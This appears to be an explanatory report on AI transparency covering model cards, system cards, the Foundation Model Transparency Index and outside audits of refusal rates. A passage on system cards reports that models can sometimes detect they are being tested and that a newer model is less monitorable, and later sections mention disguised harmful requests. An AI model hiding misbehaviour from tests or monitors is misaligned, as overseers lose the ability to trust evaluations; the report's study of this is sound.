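# Does transparency make AI systems more trustworthy and accountable? Documentation, open models and explanations

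## What do transparency, trust and accountability mean for an AI system?

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), transparency means giving outsiders information about an AI system or its developer. Supporters expect this to make AI systems more trustworthy, because developers will do better work if they have to show it. They also expect it to make developers more accountable, because outsiders will be able to catch and challenge what goes wrong. *AI and transparency* (Aula and Erkkilä, 2024) notes that transparency was the most common principle in a 2019 comparison of AI ethics guidelines. Since 2019, the European Union and California have both made some disclosure compulsory.

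The ideal of transparency is much older than AI. Aula and Erkkilä trace it to the Enlightenment, when writers began to argue that citizens can and should scrutinise their rulers, and to a Swedish law of 1766 that gave people the right to publish government documents. From the 1980s programmers made a similar case for publishing source code, and later campaigners extended it to scientific and government data, mostly arguing that openness speeds up innovation. Both arguments remain part of the debate about AI, so people who call for transparency may want quite different things. For example, a citizens' group may want to contest a decision, and a start-up may want a free model to build on.

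### Documentation, open weights and explanations

Suppose a software company trains a model to screen loan applications and sells it to a bank. The model takes in an applicant's income, debts and payment history and returns a recommendation to approve or decline. A loan officer looks at the recommendation and decides.

The company could start with *documentation*, which is written information about a model, its data or its tests that a developer publishes or gives to regulators and customers. A model card, a short standard document, would set out the model's intended use, test results and limits, for instance that it makes more mistakes about self-employed people. A datasheet would describe the training data, including which past loans the company collected, where they came from and what they are suitable for. For a deployed system such as a chatbot, developers often publish a longer report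 at release, called a system card, on its tests and safeguards. The bank's purchasing staff would read such documents before buying, and a financial regulator might ask for them later, but few applicants would ever open one.

A developer can also release the model itself. A model's *weights* are the learned numbers that determine how it turns input into output, and an *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone can download. A university researcher who had the loan model's weights could run a hundred thousand invented applications through it, changing only the postcode, to see whether the recommendations shift. But the weights do not come with the data used to train the model. *Open-source AI*, in the strict sense, means a system released with weights, code and enough information about its training data for others to study, change and rebuild it. *The California Report on Frontier AI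 Policy* (2025), which reviews options for regulating the most capable models, warns that people often confuse openness with transparency. Developers of open-weight models do tend to disclose more, but this is not guaranteed.

An *explanation* is an account of why a system gave an answer, shown to the user with the answer. The officer's screen might read "decline: monthly debts exceed 45% of income". This form of transparency is the most accessible to people without technical training. The officer can use the explanation to decide whether to follow the recommendation, and the applicant can use it to correct an error or to pay off a card and reapply. Both uses depend on the explanation being *faithful*, meaning that it describes what actually produced the answer. Software can display a plausible reason that had little to do with the calculation.

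The Mozilla report *AI Transparency in Practice* (Molavi Vasse'i and McCrosky, 2023) treats explanations as one part of transparency, along with information such as the system's purpose, the origin of its data and the name of whoever is responsible for a decision. An applicant may find that name more useful than any explanation of the model. Researchers who work on explanations sometimes write as if explanations were all there is to transparency.

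Brännström, Xanthopoulou and Jiang (2026) argue in *Transparency as Answerability* that a system is transparent *to* someone in a particular role, to the degree that it contains answers to the questions that person legitimately needs to ask, rather than simply transparent or opaque. They developed the idea while assessing a recruitment tool for a Swedish municipality, but it also applies to the bank. Suppose the model recommended approval, but the officer declined the application because the bank had used up its lending quota for the month. If the applicant asks why, the answer isn't in the model card, the weights or even the most faithful explanation of the model, because the reason lies in the bank's procedures, which the software company may never have seen. Brännström and colleagues deliberately set aside whether the person asking could understand the answer, so their test is a minimum,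 and much of the difficulty for a non-expert remains after a system passes it.

### Trust and trustworthiness

Companies and governments often say the purpose of transparency is to build trust. The British philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued for more than twenty years that this is the wrong aim. In her BBC Reith Lectures, excerpted as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* (2002), she argues that people need trust only where they lack guarantees or proof. Some trust will therefore be misplaced, so people should place it with care. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she gives the example of the fraudster Bernard Madoff's clients, who would have been better off trusting him less. "More trust is not an intelligent aim in this life", she concludes, and people should instead aim to trust only those who are trustworthy.

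Trustworthiness is how far a system or developer deserves to be relied on, while trust is what people actually give. People may trust a system or developer that doesn't deserve it, or distrust one that does. A survey in which 80% of customers said they trusted a bank's model would be evidence of the customers' attitudes but wouldn't show whether the model deserved their trust. In the lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, O'Neill says that evidence of trustworthiness consists of signs of honesty, competence and reliability, usually with respect to a particular claim or promise rather than in general.

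She is sceptical that transparency supplies such evidence. People who know that everything they write will become public may write blandly or less truthfully, and a flood of unsorted information confuses readers. She thinks deception undermines trust but secrecy often does not. She also points out that public trust seemed to decline during the years when institutions became more open. This last point is the weakest part of her case because it rests on opinion polls, and she argues at length in the same lectures that polls record what people say about trust but are poor evidence of where they place it. Her argument about checking does not depend on polls. She holds that readers can place trust well when they can trace a specific claim to a specific source and check it, and that more disclosure does not automatically make this easier. Simplifying the information doesn't reliably fix the problem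 either. School league tables are easy to read, but only because their compilers assume that exam marks in all subjects are equivalent. A model card that reduced the loan model to a single accuracy score would rest on a similar hidden assumption, that all the model's mistakes matter equally.

Some philosophers doubt that anyone can trust an AI system. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) sets out the view that trusting a person means more than relying on them, because it involves their motives, and software has no goodwill. On this view, the loan officer relies on the model without trusting it, though the applicant might trust the bank. Much of this is a matter of wording, and most writers on AI use "trust" to mean a willingness to rely on a system. But the distinction is useful because test scores are evidence of the model's reliability and give an outsider little evidence of the honesty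 of the company that ran the tests.

### Calibrated trust

Research on how people use machines has an aim similar to O'Neill's. *Who to Trust, How and Why* (2023) calls trust *calibrated* when it matches the trustworthiness of the technology. Too much trust leads people to use a system where it is unsafe, and too little leads them to leave a good one unused. A single recommendation has four possible outcomes.

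| | The officer accepts the recommendation | The officer rejects it |
|---|---|---|
| **The model is right** | Well-placed reliance: a sound applicant gets the loan | Underreliance: the officer overrides good advice |
| **The model is wrong** | Overreliance: the officer passes on the model's mistake | Well-placed refusal: the officer catches the mistake |

An officer's trust in a model can be well calibrated overall but not case by case. Suppose the model is right about 90 of every 100 applications. An officer who accepts 90% of its recommendations might look perfectly calibrated. But if she chooses them at random, she will on average accept 81 of the 90 correct recommendations and reject only 1 of the 10 wrong ones, making 82 right decisions. She would have made 90 by accepting every recommendation. To do better than the model alone, she has to be able to identify the wrong recommendations,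 and an explanation is supposed to help her do that. If it only makes her more or less willing to accept recommendations in general, whether her decisions improve depends on which ones she changes.

The table covers the officer's decisions about a system. Accountability concerns the conduct of the company that built the system and the bank that bought it, which the table leaves out. Aula and Erkkilä argue that trust and accountability compete as goals. A government that wants public trust in AI usually wants wider use, so it weighs each rule against the risk of slowing adoption, but holding companies to account may well require slowing them down.

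### What accountability requires

People use "accountability" so approvingly that it can mean almost any kind of good behaviour. Mark Bovens, a Dutch scholar of public administration, defines it more narrowly in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. His *Two Concepts of Accountability* separates this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, a quality people praise in an official or an organisation. A company can have a reputation for being accountable without having to answer to any such forum.

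Under this definition, the actor is a person or an organisation, so the bank and the software company can be accountable but the loan model cannot. The forum is a specific person or body, such as a court, a regulator, a parliament or even a journalist. Information addressed to the general public doesn't count. Bovens says that transparency is necessary for accountability but not sufficient, because nobody in particular has to examine the information. The software company would be transparent but not accountable if it published its model card and ignored every letter about it.

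Bovens interprets the other conditions loosely. The obligation can be informal, so voluntary audits count, provided that the actor feels bound to come forward and is not free to give whatever account it likes. Consequences can include fines or bad publicity, and somebody other than the forum may impose them. For example, an ombudsman without the power to punish can report to a parliament that has it. But consequences must be possible, because otherwise, in Bovens's view, the actor is merely providing information.

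### From publication to change

If transparency is only a prerequisite, its defenders must explain how it leads to anything further. Their strongest argument is a chain of steps. For the loan model, it might run as follows.

1. The company publishes information, say its error rates for different groups of applicants.
2. The figures are true, and they bear on a question that somebody has.
3. Someone who can understand them reads them, perhaps a reporter who covers consumer finance.
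4. That reader, or a person the reader informs, can do something about it: switch banks, complain, sue, open an investigation.
5. The company changes the model or the way it sells it.

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* supports the argument mainly with cases of concealment. Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but they paid for campaigns to make the question look unsettled. Lawsuits eventually forced them to release this evidence, and a 1998 settlement committed them to pay an estimated $200 billion or more over its first 25 years. AI developers likewise know more about the risks of their models than anyone outside. The tobacco history is good evidence that secrecy can be very harmful, but more mixed evidence that disclosure works. The first tobacco regulation, in 1966, was a disclosure rule requiring a one-line warning on the packet, and according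 to the report it did too little.

Disclosure can also have an effect before anyone reads it. According to *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026), one benefit of disclosure is that exposing bias deters it. A company that expects a reporter to study its error rates has a reason to reduce them before publication. This is probably the best reply to the objection that hardly anybody reads model cards. Deterrence works only as long as the company believes that someone with some power might read what it discloses.

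Political scientists studied the same sequence in other industries long before the present debate. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) call it an "action cycle". In *Full Disclosure*, they examined eighteen disclosure policies, including nutrition labels, corporate accounts and school report cards, and found that such policies are often ineffective or even counterproductive. The information was often incomplete, incomprehensible or irrelevant to the people it was meant for. In the chapter *Toward collaborative transparency*, they expect better information technology to help at every step, but not to free disclosure from politics.

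*The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applies this literature to AI and gives examples of how disclosure can fail at each step. A developer may publish nothing, or publish something that doesn't serve the purpose. A statement that the training data contain personal information doesn't tell an applicant whether her own records are included. She would need some way to query the dataset to find out. What the developer publishes may also be untrue, and checking is expensive even for simpler products. The two American agencies responsible for food labels gave up trying to verify them by random sampling. Readers may be overwhelmed, as American home-loan borrowers are by some fifty disclosure forms, which do not curb predatory lending. Readers who understand the disclosure may still have no alternative if every lender in town uses similar software. Finally,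 companies may respond to a rule in ways that don't serve its purpose. After American food producers had to declare sesame as an allergen, more of them listed it as an ingredient, since they were unlikely to be punished for over-reporting.

The argument needs all five links to hold, so a moderate weakness in each can make it weak overall. If each link held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all five would hold together about 33% of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). These numbers are only illustrative, and real links are not independent, because a strong regulator improves several at once.

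The person who reads a disclosure need not be the person who acts on it, which matters a great deal for non-experts. Kemper and Kolkman (2019) conclude in *Transparent to whom?* that nobody can hold algorithms accountable without a critical audience, and most loan applicants will never be that audience for a table of error rates. Shen and colleagues therefore want disclosure rules designed for intermediaries, such as journalists, academics and nonprofits, who can turn the table into something applicants can use. O'Neill's worry then applies to the intermediaries, because applicants have to judge whether to trust them.

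### Seeing, knowing and controlling

*Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018) raises a deeper objection to the chain. It questions the assumptions that seeing a system means knowing how it works, and that knowing how it works means being able to govern it. It lists ten limitations of the transparency ideal, several of which apply directly to the bank.

A person can look at every part of an AI system and still not understand its behaviour. Ananny and Crawford point to image-recognition software of the mid-2010s that mislabelled Black people in photographs. Its engineers had complete access to the design but could not say exactly where the fault lay. Systems also change, so a full release of the loan model's code and data would be out of date as soon as the company retrained the model. A rejection depends on the loan officer, the bank's lending targets and the records of past loans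 as well as the model, so Ananny and Crawford would have investigators examine the whole arrangement, not only the software.

Knowing what an organisation does is not enough to control it. Exposure works by shaming a business or driving away its customers, and some businesses are immune to both. Data brokers, which trade in personal information, have so far survived calls to make their industry more transparent. An organisation that must disclose its records can even protect itself by handing over so many that nobody finds the one that matters.

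The usual reply is that all this shows transparency is insufficient, but that it is still necessary. The California report treats transparency as the foundation of accountability and says independent verification has to be built on top of it. Bovens makes a similar point in calling transparency a "prerequisite". Ananny and Crawford allow only that access to code may be necessary in some cases, and they describe looking inside a system as "sometimes unnecessary and always insufficient".

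Whether they are right depends on how broadly one defines transparency. No forum can question a bank about a model it has never heard of, so some information has to reach it, but that doesn't make any one of the three forms indispensable. For example, an auditor could send the bank pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's sex and compare the answers, without a model card, the weights or an explanation. Aula and Erkkilä describe such audits as a way to examine systems that stay closed. The reply therefore holds for transparency in general but not for any particular form. Someone who wants a law to require model cards or open weights has to show what that form adds for the people who would use it.

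Even if transparency is necessary for accountability, it may do harm when the other requirements are missing. Aula and Erkkilä warn that selective transparency can give users a false sense of security. If a regulator put off an inspection because of the loan model's documentation, the applicants would be worse off than if the company had published nothing.

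## What do developers publish about their models, and what do they leave out?

Nearly every widely used AI model now comes with some documentation, from a few lines on a download page to a report of several hundred pages. Developers of the best-known models write at length about what a model can do and how they tested it. They say far less about the data and computing power used to build it, or about how people use it after release.

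### From datasheets to system cards

Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in *Datasheets for Datasets* (2018) that every dataset come with a document like the ones manufacturers supply with electronic components. Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at Google, proposed the equivalent for models in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). They wanted each card to include test results for separate groups of people as well as overall.

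Members of Mitchell's group later moved to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, and the platform made the model card a standard file for each model. But Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) point out in *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* that the sections on bias, risks and limits stayed optional, and developers often write little in them.

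A system card has to cover more than the model, since customers of a chatbot or a coding agent are also affected by its safeguards and settings. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) of 1 September, for example, covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different levels of safeguards, so a description of the weights alone would not distinguish them. Fable is the version for general use, and its extra safeguards stop it from doing certain tasks in biology and cybersecurity.

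OpenAI published a system card for its model GPT-6 Astra in the same month. One section covers *alignment*, meaning whether the model behaves as its developer and users intend. In it, OpenAI explains how the alignment tests relate to the model's training, and warns that the tests are weaker evidence because a model can sometimes detect that it is being tested. The card also describes a monitoring system, separate from the model, that checks for misaligned behaviour whenever a customer's copy of Astra uses tools.

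OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which summarises the system card, describes a simulation the company ran on more than 54,000 of its own coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI also reports that Astra's "monitorability", roughly how easily a monitor can detect misbehaviour, is lower than Sol's. This makes the first result harder to interpret, because a monitor that detects less could also raise fewer flags. Readers can raise this doubt only because OpenAI published the unflattering result too, which is a point in favour of system cards.

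Developers differ in what they document. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared documents for five leading models of late 2025. OpenAI's document for GPT-5 had the most on safety tests, including attempts by several outside organisations to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic's document for Claude 4.5 described the system as a whole in the most detail and included studies of the model's inner workings. Google's for Gemini 3 had sections on training data and architecture, and Meta's for Llama 4 emphasised the environmental footprint. A customer comparing all five models on a single risk may find that only some of the documents cover it.

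Few non-experts will read any of them. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a website that catalogues 28 such documents from nine developers, puts the Astra card at 28,000 words, nearly two hours of reading at 250 words a minute. Anthropic's June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 has 319 pages. A reviewer who reads these documents whenever a major model comes out admits in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 The System Card* to skipping parts of the card. Free Systems has turned its 28 documents into illustrated trading cards that visitors can compare. Non-experts depend on intermediaries like this, though a trading card necessarily leaves out most of the caveats.

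Developers do sometimes maintain long documentation carefully. Two days after publishing the June card, Anthropic added a changelog, and Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) now lists corrections, such as those to figures that named the wrong model. This seems unusual, since Mamirov and colleagues found that developers often don't update a model's documentation when they update the model.

### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

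The documents differ so much that it is hard to compare companies by reading them. Since 2023, researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities have tried to compare companies systematically with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. It scores companies that develop foundation models, the large general-purpose models that others build products on.

The index consists of 100 yes-or-no indicators, each worth one point. In the latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), 34 indicators cover what went into the model, such as data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover what happens afterwards, such as who uses the model and how the company deals with misuse. One indicator is whether the company says how much computing power it used in the final training run, and another is whether it has published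 a policy that protects whistleblowers.

The researchers ask each company to choose its flagship model and write a report that addresses all 100 indicators. If an important company declines, they compile a report themselves from public sources. Two researchers then score every indicator independently and discuss any differences. In 2025 their first scores agreed in 89.4% of 1,300 cases. The companies then see their scores and can contest them or disclose more. These responses raised the average 2025 score by almost ten points, and the Israeli developer AI21 Labs gained 19.

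| Developer | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Who wrote the 2025 report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | Company |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | Company |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | Company |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | Researchers |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | Company |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | Company |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | Company |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | Researchers |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | Company |
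| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | Researchers |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | Researchers |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | Researchers |
| xAI | – | – | 14 | Researchers |
| **Average for the year** | **37** | **58** | **41** | |

The yearly averages include developers that appeared only in earlier editions. Wan and colleagues give scores of 43 for Anthropic and 28 for Meta in one passage, but only 46 and 31 fit their average of 40.69. No newer edition had appeared by early December 2026, so the latest scores are for the flagship models of spring 2025, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.

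Companies disclosed least about their training data. They averaged 15% of the available points on basic properties such as the amount of data and the languages in it, and eight of the thirteen companies earned none. They averaged 26% on computing power, 25% on how people use the model and 29% on its impact. Ten companies gave no figures for the energy, carbon emissions or water involved in building their models. Only IBM named its sources of licensed data, although news organisations have reported widely on such deals.

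All thirteen developers published terms of use and a log of changes. Twelve published tests of what their model can do, but only four assessed its risks before release and reported the results at release. Wan and colleagues attribute this difference to incentives. Good capability scores help sell a model, and terms of use can help a company defend itself in court, whereas publishing a risk may help someone sue the company.

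The type of customer also seems to matter. The four companies that sell mainly to businesses averaged 68 points, the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30, and the two consumer companies averaged 23. These groups are small, but the pattern makes sense. A bank that builds a product on someone else's model takes on its risks and can ask about the training data before signing a contract, while a person who downloads a chatbot app has no such bargaining power. If this explanation is right, companies disclose most to customers who can already protect their own interests fairly well.

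Companies also give reasons for withholding information. Copyright lawsuits discourage them from describing their training data. Google told the researchers that exact figures for computing power could reveal its approach to competitors, and that details about data could help someone "poison" a model by planting corrupted material. Wan and colleagues reply that companies in the same market behave very differently. IBM earned all 34 points for disclosing what went into its model, while Midjourney and Mistral earned none, so disclosure must depend a good deal on what each company chooses.

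The comparison with IBM is only partly fair. IBM estimates that one of its Granite 3 models cost $10 million in total, and it advertises transparency to business customers as a reason to buy. A company racing to build the most capable model probably has more to lose from the same disclosures. Developers disclose least about the models that, by outside estimates, used the most computing power. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can publish nearly everything on the list, but not how much OpenAI or Google would lose by doing so.

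### Why did scores fall in 2025?

Much of the fall from 58 to about 41 has causes other than an industry-wide loss of transparency, although Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) presents it as such a loss.

The researchers rewrote the index for 2025. Of its 100 indicators, 55 were new, 36 were revised, split or merged versions of old ones, and nine stayed the same. Many became stricter. For example, a company could previously earn a point for describing its model's capabilities as generally as "text generation", but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for. A few indicators became easier to meet, as companies now need to name only their five largest data sources rather than all of them, and can earn a point for saying that a supplier holds the information they lack.

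The list of companies changed too. The five developers that dropped out after 2024 had averaged about 63 points, while the four newcomers averaged about 22. The average score of the nine companies in both editions fell from 55 to 49, about a third of the headline drop. Two of those nine, Anthropic and Mistral, wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which matters because a company can include unpublished information in its report. The average for the seven that wrote reports in both years fell from 56 to 54, but some of their individual scores changed much more, with IBM gaining 31 points and Meta losing 29.

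The 21-point rise in 2024 also needs caution. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index v1.1* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) used the same 100 indicators as the first edition but relied on reports requested from companies, whereas the 2023 team had searched the internet. Developers supplied new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The public learned more as a result, but the rise is weak evidence of what companies would have published if nobody had asked.

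Statements about the same topic in consecutive years are better evidence of a decline. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power, but a year later it named no provider. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data, which it had given as 1.2 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model processes), and its estimates of computing power, energy use and carbon emissions. In the system card for GPT-4, OpenAI described how reviewers and automated systems catch customers who break its rules, and how it responds, including with bans. It wrote much less about this in the card for o3. Meta listed the kinds of behaviour it tried to prevent in Llama 2, but for Llama 4 it published neither such a list nor a technical report. Google published a model card and technical report for Gemini 2.5, but so late that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept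 its public commitments.

These companies declined to say about a new model what they had said about an older one, but they didn't retract the earlier information. Some of the other cases that Wan and colleagues list as regressions are also debatable. Meta gave the number of chips it used to train Llama 2 (16,000), but for Llama 4 it gave only the type of chip and the total running time, 7.38 million hours. The running time is arguably more helpful for estimating energy use. Mistral lost a point because its flagship model no longer had open weights, which is a change of business strategy rather than a refusal to answer.

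Companies have become less willing to take part. According to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), 74% of those contacted agreed to write a report in 2024, but only 30% did in 2025. Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said its team was too busy, and another said that this type of transparency doesn't suit companies that sell to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

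A low score can therefore mean that a company is secretive, or that it didn't do the work of preparing a report. Reports written by companies averaged 54 points, and those compiled by the researchers averaged 25. Wan and colleagues try to separate the two explanations with six indicators that a company can satisfy only by publishing something anyone could find, such as terms of use or model weights. On these, companies that wrote reports averaged 4.6 out of six and the others 3.5. The companies that took part therefore seem somewhat more open, but the gap is much smaller than on the full index.

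The choice of questions affects a transparency score at least as much as effort does. Mamirov and colleagues had language models search for public documents and score them on a scale that gives 45% of the weight to safety tests and critical risks. xAI scored about 80% on that scale but 14 out of 100 in the index. Some of the difference may be real progress, since the index scored xAI's Grok 3 and the later study also covered Grok 4.1, which came with a document on refusals and dangerous uses. But the automated scale mostly rewards detailed discussion of a topic, while many of the index's indicators require a particular fact, such as the cost of the model, so anyone who quotes a transparency score should say what the scale counts.

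### What ordinary model cards leave out

The index covers a handful of large companies. Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, many of them made by small teams or individuals, and developers who build on these models often have only the model card to rely on. If the company behind the loan software had started from one of these models, it might know about the model's weaknesses only from the card.

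In the largest study of model cards, *What's documented in AI?* (2024), Liang and colleagues analysed about 32,000 of them. Developers filled in the section on training most consistently and often left out evaluation and limitations. *MetaGAI* (2026), which tests the automatic writing of model cards, cites these omissions as a reason for the work.

Chae and colleagues studied a more recent sample, the 500 most-downloaded open-weight models in January 2026, and found a card for all but two. About 75% of the cards had some safety-related content, but the researchers identified it by keyword search, which can also count generic disclaimers such as "may generate harmful content". They found many of these disclaimers, which don't tell the reader which harms the developer tested for or when the safeguards fail. Few cards explained whether the developer had trained the model on another model's output,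 so users usually could not tell whether some of its behaviour came from another model.

A model card can also contain very little. Toma, Grewal and Bezemer (2026), in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM*, looked at 1,000 of the most popular models on Hugging Face and found cards for 993. Of the 926 cards in English, only 231, or about one in four, had at least 1,000 words of description, excluding code. A good card can be shorter than that, but it would be difficult to cover intended use, data, test results by group and limits in a few paragraphs.

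Mamirov and colleagues graded 100 Hugging Face model cards by topic. More than 90% covered the model's architecture, the computing power it needs and some measure of performance. About 65% mentioned safety tests, and about 60% mentioned bias or unsuitable uses, often in a sentence or two. Over 80% had nothing on interpretability, meaning how to understand why the model gives the answers it does. This gap affects anyone who later has to explain a model's decision to a customer. Published information can also be hard to find, since developers put instructions for use under 97 different headings.

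Comparing these percentages with those of Liang and colleagues doesn't show that cards have improved. A sample of 100 or 500, particularly of popular models, leaves out most of the neglected pages in a collection of 32,000. The newer studies also count a topic as present if the card mentions it at all.

In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) drew up 43 requirements, mainly from 26 guidelines on ethics and AI, and checked ten model cards against them. Earlier researchers had praised five of the cards, and the other five were for models then trending on Hugging Face. All ten described the quality of the data, the training process or the results. Six assessed the risks of using the model, and none explained how the developer protected the privacy of people in the data. Ten cards are too few for meaningful percentages, but since half were supposed to be good examples,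 a few careless authors are unlikely to explain the omissions.

*Ethical sourcing* covers where training material came from and how the people who produced it were treated. In *ES-Trace* (2026), researchers checked the cards of 26 models that write computer code against 20 aspects of ethical sourcing, scoring each aspect from 0 to 5. The average score was 1.77, and 55% of the scores were zero because the card contained no evidence. The aspects that developers neglected most concerned labour and social effects. Developers write cards for customers, not for the people with most at stake in these areas, such as workers who label data.

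Popularity doesn't seem to push developers to write more. Among the 500 models that Chae and colleagues examined, downloads explained less than 1% of the variation in how much governance-related language a card contained. The developer's identity mattered far more. Cards from Google and Meta had many safety-related terms, while cards for Alibaba's Qwen models had few. Liang and colleagues had found a hint that documentation and downloads are linked. When they added detailed cards to 42 popular models with little or no documentation, weekly downloads tended to rise. Both findings can be true, because a model without a proper card may lose some users, while a longer section on risks appears to attract few new ones once a card covers the basics.

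### Does writing documentation change what developers do?

Documentation might be worthwhile even if outsiders hardly read it. A developer who has to describe a model's limits may look for them, and an engineer who reads a datasheet may decide against using the dataset. These changes would help people affected by the model, such as a loan applicant who has never heard of model cards. Only a few small studies have tested whether documentation has these effects.

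In *Datasheets for Datasets help ML Engineers Notice and Understand Ethical Issues in Training Data* (2021), Karen Boyd asked 23 machine-learning engineers to think aloud while working on a task that involved a dataset with deliberate ethical problems. The eleven who also received a datasheet opened it and raised ethical issues earlier and more often than the other twelve. The result is encouraging but modest, because the engineers knew that a researcher was listening, and noticing a problem in a single session doesn't mean an engineer would refuse to ship a product.

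For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger and colleagues interviewed 14 practitioners at one large technology company and had them describe their own data by answering questions from Gebru's datasheet. The participants didn't connect the questions with responsible AI, and they often struggled to work out what someone unfamiliar with the data would need to know. They wanted documentation to fit into their existing tools and to be automatic wherever possible.

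Together, the two studies suggest that a datasheet helps engineers who read it more than those who write it, which fits poorly with the theory that writing makes developers reflect. But the studies had 37 participants in total and used quite different methods, so they can't settle the question. Neither compares finished models built with and without documentation.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index offers some evidence that ranking companies can change what they disclose. After the 2024 edition, several companies had set up internal procedures for gathering the information it covers. Bommasani and colleagues think the index probably contributed to the new disclosures, though they say it is very hard to establish why a company changes its behaviour. They cite a study of a similar ranking, which covers technology companies' policies on privacy and free expression. Interviews with 11 companies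 and 14 civil society groups suggested that this ranking had a clear influence. Such rankings may change what companies disclose, or how well they tailor their documents to the criteria, without changing how they build models. Some disclosures also stopped in 2025, which suggests that the effect can wear off.

Developers often treat documentation as a chore, and language models can now do much of it. Toma and colleagues used a language model to write model cards for 48 models from the models' research papers and technical files. Slightly over half of the cards were entirely correct, and most of the others had only minor errors. This is a clear gain for readers who would otherwise have no documentation. But developers who leave the card to a language model aren't prompted to think about their own model's limits, and the generated text differed most from the human version in sections that call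 for judgement, such as "Caveats and Recommendations".

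## Can outsiders check what a developer says about its model?

Anyone can notice gaps in a model card, but checking whether its contents are true requires testing the model or going through the developer's records, and often only the developer has done so. Rumman Chowdhury, the chief executive of Humane Intelligence, complained at a workshop that "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*.

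### How much does a refusal rate show?

Suppose a developer reports in a model card that its chatbot refused 297 of 300 harmful requests, or 99%. Even if the report is accurate, three failures are too few to estimate the failure rate precisely. Another 300 requests of the same kind might well have produced one failure or five.

Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of repeated tests. The Wilson interval is a version that suits rates close to 0% or 100%. It contains every true failure rate *p* for which the observed rate, here 1%, lies within 1.96 standard errors:

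|0.01 − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 300)

The failure rates that satisfy this run from about 0.34% to 2.90%, so the refusal rate is probably between about 97.1% and 99.7%. If users sent a million similar requests, the chatbot would comply with roughly 3,400 to 29,000 of them. A test of 3,000 requests with the same 1% failure rate would have narrowed this range to roughly 7,000 to 14,200.

The interval accounts only for chance variation among requests similar to the 300 that the developer chose. Blunt requests are easier to refuse than ones disguised as fiction or homework. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, show how far the choice of prompts can change a result. They tested one of Alibaba's Qwen models for stereotyped language about Christian and Muslim men and women, and counted a rate above 5% as a problem. The rate exceeded 5% for all four groups when the model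 continued a story, but for none of them when it wrote a personnel memo. An auditor who used only one of these tasks could honestly have reported either a problem or no problem, depending on the task.

The interval also can't show whether the 300 requests were in the model's training data. If they were, the model may have learned to refuse them without learning to refuse others like them. Wan and colleagues found that no company in their 2025 index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. One remedy is to test models on questions that developers have never seen. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has launched a programme of this kind, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

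The interval also doesn't cover anything that happens after the test. The developer may retrain the model, loosen a filter or connect the chatbot to the internet, and the 99% then describes an outdated version. A rate per request also understates the chance that a persistent person will get a harmful answer. If every attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts aren't independent, but people who want harmful answers tend to try again.

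### What does each level of access allow?

Outsiders need more than the card to answer these questions. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) distinguished several levels of access, mostly using terms from software testing.

| Access | What the outsider gets | What it adds in the refusal example |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Can send requests and read the answers | New requests, including disguised ones, and a second count of refusals |
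| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as the probability of each possible next word | Signs that the model nearly complied when it refused |
| White-box | The weights and all internal calculations, with the ability to train the model further | Whether the model still has the dangerous knowledge |
| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, internal test results and other records | How the developer chose the 300 requests, and whether they were in the training data |

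At the time, as far as the public knew, outside audits of the leading closed models consisted of black-box queries and a little documentation, such as model cards. Some companies defended this arrangement. While lobbying the European Union in 2021, Google had argued that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, and gave testing inputs and outputs as an example.

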